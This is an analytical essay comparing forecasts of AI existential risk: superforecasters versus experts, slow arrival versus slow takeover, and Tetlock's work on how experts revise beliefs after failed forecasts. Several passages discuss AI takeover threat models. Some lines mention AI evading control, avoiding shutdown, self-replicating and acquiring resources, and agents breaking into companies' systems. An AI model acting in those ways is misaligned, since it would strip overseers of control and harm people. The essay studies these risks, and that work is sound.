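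The individual reviews from 2022 also show that reviewers who agreed about timing could disagree about risk. Nine reviewers gave the first premise at least an 80% chance. Eight of them gave a single estimate of overall risk, and those estimates ranged from 0.000009% to 15%. All five reviewers who gave the first premise 20% or less put the overall risk at 0.5% or lower. Expecting slow progress was enough to keep an estimate low, but many reviewers who didn't expect it also gave low estimates.

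Between September 2022 and May 2023, which included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the superforecasters' median for the timing premise (powerful AI by 2070) rose from 67.5% to 80%, but their median for disempowerment fell from 13.5% to 5%. It is hard to tell whether they became more worried overall, because their stated estimate rose from 0.3% to 1% while the product of their six medians fell from 0.9% to 0.2%. New people had also joined the group, so neither change necessarily means that anyone changed their mind.

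### Slow arrival and slow takeover

The disempowerment premise also has a 2070 deadline, so a superforecaster might give it 5% because they think AI will never disempower humanity, or because they think it might, but not that soon. Answers to the review's extra questions suggest that the second view was fairly common. Superforecasters gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2070 and, if it did, a 6% chance that loss of control over it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Their overall estimate for 2070 was 1%, so the chance of catastrophe by 2070 if AGI arrives by then is at most 1 ÷ 0.4, or 2.5%. More than half of the 6% would therefore fall between 2070 and 2200, if the medians can be compared this way.

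The survey after the XPT found a similar pattern. Assuming AGI by 2070, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction was 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200, so two-thirds of the risk fell in the 22nd century, at least thirty years after AGI arrived. The AI experts' median was 6% by 2100 and 7% by 2200, which puts most of their risk before 2100. Given the question's wording, some of the superforecasters' extra two points may reflect other causes of extinction, but the experts answered the same question and added only one point.

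Slow progress can mean that powerful AI takes a long time to arrive, or that it arrives soon but takes a long time to gain control over people. The skeptics in the 2023 project mostly expected the second. They gave powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, but their median date for AI displacing humans as the main force in the world was 2450.

A rough calculation suggests that the skeptics' risk estimate depends much more on when AI displaces humans than on whether powerful AI arrives by 2100. Suppose the chance of displacement is the same every year from 2023, and that existential catastrophe can only happen after displacement. The skeptics' median date of 2450 then implies about a 12% chance of displacement by 2100, while the concerned group's median date of 2045 implies about 91%. A skeptic who accepted the earlier date and changed nothing else would have to multiply their risk estimate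 by nearly eight, from 0.12% to about 0.9%. Going from 90% confident to certain that powerful AI will arrive by 2100 would multiply the original estimate by at most 1.11.

The constant yearly chance is a crude assumption, since a takeover is much more likely once powerful AI exists. Three of the eleven skeptics also said that AI would never displace humans, and some participants thought displacement need not be bad. Even so, the comparison shows that beliefs about when powerful AI will arrive could make a large difference. The skeptics also raised timing in their written arguments. Rosenberg and colleagues report the argument that 2100 is too early for AI dangerous enough to cause extinction, even if it will exist eventually. One skeptic, Flint, thought extinction would first require AI with "major physical penetration in our lives".

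The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* traces the long delay skeptics expected between powerful AI and AI dominance partly to a broader belief that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group reasoned from the extinction of many large mammals after humans reached most continents, and expected humanity to be in similar trouble once AI became much more capable than humans. The institute's explanation for the delay is tentative, since it lists the delay as a question for further research.

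Neither kind of slowness explains the whole gap. After accepting a 2045 date for displacement, the imaginary skeptic would still put the risk at 0.9%, compared with the concerned group's 20%. Part of the remaining gap comes from the difficulty of killing the last survivors. The skeptics gave a 1% chance that, before 2100, AI kills more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period, which is about eight times their estimate for existential catastrophe. But the concerned group gave 32%, so most of the disagreement remains even when the outcome allows for millions of survivors. The rest seems to be about whether AI would want to harm people and whether people could stop it.

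For skeptics like these, the low estimate depends much more on a slow takeover than on a slow arrival of AGI. Benchmark scores mostly measure how soon capabilities arrive, so a forecaster could have been badly wrong about them without the more important belief being tested. Earlier arrival still raises the risk, because it leaves more time for a slow takeover before 2100: 65 years if AGI arrives in 2035, compared with 40 if it arrives in 2060. If the yearly chance of takeover after arrival is small and constant, the extra years alone would raise the chance of a takeover this century by roughly 60%.

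## Can a forecaster reasonably miss on benchmarks and keep a low risk estimate?

A forecaster who expects any AI takeover to be slow can be badly wrong about benchmarks and still need to raise their risk estimate only modestly. But this assumes the forecaster's other beliefs are sound, such as how hard it would be for AI to seize power and how well people would resist. Someone who misjudged how fast AI would improve may have misjudged these too, and nobody can check them by waiting a few years.

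### The case for trusting the skeptics less

Random forecasting mistakes fall on both sides of the truth, but the XPT's superforecasters were too low on all four AI questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* similarly reports that by the second year of Steinhardt's results, machine learning researchers had become better calibrated while superforecasters were still underestimating progress. Repeated mistakes in one direction suggest a mistaken belief, perhaps that big changes usually take longer than enthusiasts expect.

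That belief also supports low risk estimates. It partly explains why the 2023 skeptics expected centuries between powerful AI and AI dominance. The superforecasters may have applied it to other dangers too. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, notes that they gave lower estimates than the domain experts in most of the tournament's risk categories. They didn't apply it to everything, since they were too optimistic about green hydrogen. Still, if the belief misled them about AI benchmarks, it deserves less trust when they use it to forecast AI's effects by 2100.

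The misses look more one-sided than they are because mistaken forecasts of slow progress are exposed sooner than mistaken forecasts of fast progress. A forecaster who expected Olympiad gold in 2035 learned of the mistake in 2025, but one who expects AGI in 2030 can't learn of a mistake until then. This may explain part of the Olympiad result, but not the results on MATH, MMLU or QuALITY. Those forecasts were for scores on a set date, so one that was too high would have been exposed as soon as one that was too low.

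Participants' accounts also suggest that many superforecasters had not studied AI closely. Peter McCluskey's main success was in persuading a man who found it a great mystery how an AI could understand causes. McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his mathematical treatment of cause and effect, and the man came to think the problem might be solvable. McCluskey suspected the man had similar doubts they never discussed. Another participant recalled that only about a third of their group joined the discussion, and that one member thought humanity could not die out unless God decided it should.

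A survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Studying the subject may not be what makes people worry, because people who are already worried have more reason to study it. The 2023 skeptics are a counterexample, since most of them spent dozens of hours on the arguments and their median estimate hardly moved.

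Alexander had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, but lowered it to between 20% and 25% because of the tournament. He would have lowered it further if the superforecasters' reasons hadn't sounded so weak in McCluskey's account. He also considered whether their estimates were already out of date. Between summer 2022 and July 2023, the Metaculus estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe had risen from 6% to 15%. If the superforecasters' estimate had grown by the same factor, it would have gone from about 2% to 5%. Alexander doubted that it would, because recent events mainly suggested that AI would come sooner, and most participants already expected AGI by 2100. LEAP's superforecasters gave a median of 2.4% in 2026, which so far supports his view.

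### Skilled forecasters who were much more worried

Like the superforecasters, the members of Samotsvety had good forecasting records. The group published estimates from 11 of them in September 2022, while the XPT was still running (Samotsvety, 2022). It also gave separate figures for the five who had not been highly engaged in effective altruism before joining the group, to reduce that movement's influence on the results.

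| Question | All 11 | The five | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 10–70% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% | 45–80% |
| Takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, if no other catastrophe comes first | 25% | 14% | 3–91.5% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4–98% |

Samotsvety's 25% is 66 times the XPT superforecasters' 0.38%, but the comparison is unfair because the 25% is for an AI takeover, which could leave many people alive, and the 0.38% is for extinction. The two groups also disagreed about timing. In a survey after the XPT, its superforecasters gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070. Samotsvety used almost exactly the same definition and gave it a 32% chance within 20 years.

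It is fairer to compare Samotsvety with the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's argument, using forecasts that assume AGI arrives by 2070. Those superforecasters put the chance that loss of control over AGI would then cause an existential catastrophe by 2200 at 6%. Samotsvety's figure is about six times as high for the whole group and four times as high for the five. The real gap may be smaller still, because Samotsvety's question also covered other ways AI could cause a catastrophe. This comparison removes most of the 66-fold difference, but it still leaves a serious disagreement between good forecasters.

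Samotsvety's numbers also have weaknesses. For each question, the group dropped the highest and lowest forecasts and took the geometric mean of the odds for the rest, so each figure for the five members rests on only three forecasts. Some members joined through social connections, which the post says tilted the group toward effective altruism. The post gives no reasons for the forecasts because the members didn't have time to write them down. A comment on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* gives some reasons to prefer the XPT, such as its larger sample and the money its participants had at stake. But the commenter also guessed that Samotsvety's members had thought about the subject for longer and knew more about the technology.

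Samotsvety, whose risk estimates were among the highest, had also badly underestimated progress on MATH when Steinhardt hired it. A benchmark miss therefore can't by itself discredit a low risk estimate.

### Were the more accurate forecasters more worried?

If the failed forecasts revealed poor judgment about risk, the least accurate participants might have had unusually low risk estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this by dividing XPT participants into four groups by accuracy on the resolved questions and comparing the groups' median risk estimates for 2100. It also calculated the correlation between accuracy and each risk estimate. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

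This result helps the skeptics, but it also weakens one reason for deferring to them. In Philip Tetlock's twenty-year study of political experts, which LeCompte summarizes in *Expert Political Judgment*, people who did better on short-range forecasts also did better on long-range ones and on subjects outside their field. If that holds for AI, the opinions of the XPT's most accurate participants should count for more, but those participants were neither more nor less worried than the others.

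The test was also a poor one for AI. It measured accuracy across all 38 questions, and the four prominent AI questions make up only about a tenth of them. Suppose accuracy on those four has a correlation *r* with risk estimates, while accuracy on the other 34 has none. If every question has equal weight and scores on different questions are unrelated, the overall correlation would be

*r* × √(4 ÷ 38) ≈ 0.32*r*.

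A moderate correlation of 0.3 on the AI questions would shrink to about 0.1. With 169 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the institute would probably have missed it.

People who underestimated one AI benchmark probably underestimated the others. If scores on the four AI questions had a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the 0.3 would shrink only to 0.14, which is still slightly too small to detect. Some of the other 34 questions also concerned AI, which would make a real relationship easier to detect, but one could still easily have gone undetected.

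The institute's post about the results gives no correlation for the AI questions alone, which would be far more useful here. Across all participants, accuracy on those questions would probably correlate with worry about AI, because the domain experts were both more accurate and more worried. But the experts differed from the superforecasters in other ways, including their ties to effective altruism. The best comparison would be whether, among superforecasters only, those who came closest on MATH and the Olympiad had also been more worried.

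### When expecting little change works

Expecting little change is usually a good habit, and it could still produce good forecasts of catastrophe even though it produced bad forecasts of benchmarks. LeCompte reports that Tetlock's experts gave too much probability to change, and that specialists overpredicted rare events more than well-informed amateurs did. The no-change rule did well in the XPT partly because rare events didn't happen, and human extinction is more like those events than like a score on the MATH benchmark.

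Forecasters who give every unprecedented disaster a tiny probability will look accurate until one happens, so a good record on rare events is weak evidence that their estimates for the worst ones are right. AI might also make such disasters more likely.

Skeptics can also argue that benchmark scores are weak evidence of real-world power. Some evidence suggests that this was part of the disagreement in 2022. McCluskey quotes the tournament's organizers as finding that superforecasters and experts differed little or not at all on the three benchmark questions for 2030. He concluded that much of the dispute was over whether good scores indicate general intelligence or only training for narrow tasks. If so, superforecasters could expect high scores without being very concerned. But both groups may have expected scores near the maximum by 2030, which would hide a disagreement about how quickly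 AI would get there.

The biology trial supports the skeptics, because although AI had matched leading virologists on a written test, it gave beginners in a laboratory little measurable help. But the agents that broke into real companies' systems in 2026 were acting outside any benchmark, so a forecaster who sets aside a high MATH score out of distrust for benchmarks can't set aside those incidents for the same reason.

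### Why neither side moved

Motivated reasoning could also explain why people kept their estimates. Ideal Bayesian reasoners treat a well-informed opponent's opinion as evidence, so four months of argument should have brought the participants' estimates closer together. Karger and colleagues think participants instead looked for evidence that confirmed their views, since forecasts about the distant future were unlikely to embarrass them.

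This evidence of bias comes from strong proponents of AI risk, whose forecasts were extreme only for the long run. But an unbiased forecaster who thinks AI will become dangerous only when it is far more capable would give the same pattern of answers. The proponents also overestimated how worried others were, which is harder to explain without bias because the tournament rewarded them for guessing correctly.

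The skeptics changed their estimates just as little, and their forecasts for 2100 were equally safe from being proven wrong soon. Any bias on their part would be harder to see because very low estimates look alike. Saying 0.01% instead of 0.4% cuts the estimate by a factor of forty, but it looks like a much smaller change than a tenfold move from 3% to 30%.

### What experts do when their forecasts fail

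Tetlock compared how much political experts revised their beliefs with how much they should have. The experts said how confident they were in their own view of the world and how likely an outcome would be if that view, or a rival one, were correct. He then used Bayes' rule to calculate the revision their answers required. *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* describes how he followed experts' reactions as events confirmed or contradicted such forecasts.

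Borrowing terms from an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, he classified experts as hedgehogs, who explain the world through one big idea, or foxes, who draw on many ideas and criticize their own. LeCompte reports that hedgehogs made 19% of the required revision after a failed forecast and 80% after a successful one, while foxes made 59% and 60%. Both groups therefore revised too little, but only hedgehogs revised much less after failure than after success.

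A made-up example shows how much this can matter. An expert is 70% confident that AI progress will be slow. They think a certain high benchmark score is 10% likely if they are right and 50% likely if progress is fast. AI reaches that score but falls short on a second benchmark with the same odds, as the expert expected. The table shows their confidence in slow progress at each stage.

| | At first | After the miss | After the success |
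|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 70% | 32% | 46% |
| Fox | 70% | 47% | 56% |
| Hedgehog | 70% | 63% | 73% |

After one failure and one success, the hedgehog is more confident than at the start, although the failure was much stronger evidence.

Nobody has measured superforecasters' views on AI risk in this way. Superforecasters are probably closer to foxes, since Tetlock found that foxes forecast better and superforecasters are chosen for their accuracy. If a risk estimate should have risen from 0.38% to 0.83%, a typical fox would have raised it to about 0.65%. A survey of a few dozen people could easily miss a change that small, so the nearly unchanged group medians don't show that superforecasters behaved like hedgehogs.

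Tetlock's experts used seven defenses when their forecasts failed. They argued that:

- the test was logically flawed;
- an unlikely outside shock had intervened;
- they had almost been right;
- they were right but too early;
- the future is hopelessly unpredictable;
- they had made the right mistake, because it was better to be safe than sorry;
- they had been unlucky.

Both sides of the AI debate can excuse their missed forecasts. A skeptic whose benchmark forecasts were wrong can say that the benchmarks were a poor test. Someone who expected AGI by 2027 can say that it is merely late, or that warning too early was better than warning too late.

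Any of these defenses may be true, but Tetlock's experts were suspect because they used them selectively. Collins points out in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that experts often asked for credit for near misses, but almost none offered the same credit to rivals whose predictions had failed. Some who started out confident in their own forecasting ended up doubting that anyone could forecast. LeCompte reports that giving partial credit for near misses closed the gap between hedgehogs and foxes only when the adjustment was implausibly large.

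People don't learn from results if they have an explanation ready for every one. Tetlock (2007), in *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, recalls how American political advisers responded to the rise of Mikhail Gorbachev and the collapse of the Soviet Union. Liberals had been sure that Ronald Reagan was a dangerous idiot, and conservatives had been sure that the Soviet Union was permanent. Both sides rationalized their wrong predictions.

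### Telling a good reason from an excuse

A skeptic whose forecasts of AI progress failed may now give another reason for a low risk estimate. That reason is more credible if the skeptic stated it before the forecasts failed, because it can't be an excuse for the failure. It should also be possible for events to prove it wrong. Several of the skeptics' main reasons meet the first condition fairly well.

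| Reason for a low estimate | When skeptics gave it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Killing the last survivors is physically very hard | 2022 | New technology that could do it |
| Society will respond to the danger | 2022 | Serious AI disasters that governments and companies fail to act on |
| AI that writes excellent code isn't thereby dangerous | 2023 | Such AI seeking power or evading control |
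| AI will take centuries to gain control over people | 2023 | People handing major decisions to AI within a few years |

The 2023 reasons were written down after GPT-4 but before most of the results that XPT forecasters missed. Someone who gave those reasons then can reasonably keep a low estimate now, but a skeptic who relied only on slow progress at the time can't claim them just because others had given them.

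The expectation that AI will take centuries to gain control does worst on the second count, because nobody alive today can check the skeptics' median date of 2450. A skeptic who relies on that expectation should say what it implies for the next five or ten years, for example which decisions companies and governments will still refuse to hand over to AI.

A reason that appears only after a failed forecast isn't always an excuse, because the forecaster may have learned something new. Gary Marcus began to worry about who controls AI only after Grok's failures in 2025. That worry raised his risk estimate, so he can't have adopted it to protect a low one.

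How a forecaster reached a low estimate also helps show whether keeping it is reasonable. Suppose someone starts with a 12% risk, then divides it by three because they expect slow progress and by ten because they think killing everyone is hard. That leaves 0.4%. If they stop expecting slow progress, their estimate should rise to 1.2%. To stay at 0.4%, they would have to decide at the same time that killing everyone is three times as hard as they had thought. That could happen, but they should be able to say what new evidence about survival changed their mind.

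Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, propose a way to make such changes visible. Rival schools of thought would agree in advance how far each should revise its beliefs after a given result, and a scorecard would reward those that made the agreed revisions. Tetlock and colleagues name the scorecard after Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science who distinguished theory revisions that lead to successful new predictions from those that only explain away failures.

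The 2023 project came close to this by recording skeptics' conditional estimates, though it did not hold anyone to them. Two skeptics said they would raise their estimates to 5% if evaluators found that AI could replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. If evaluators do find this and either skeptic then decides it doesn't matter, that skeptic should have to explain what they have learned since 2023.
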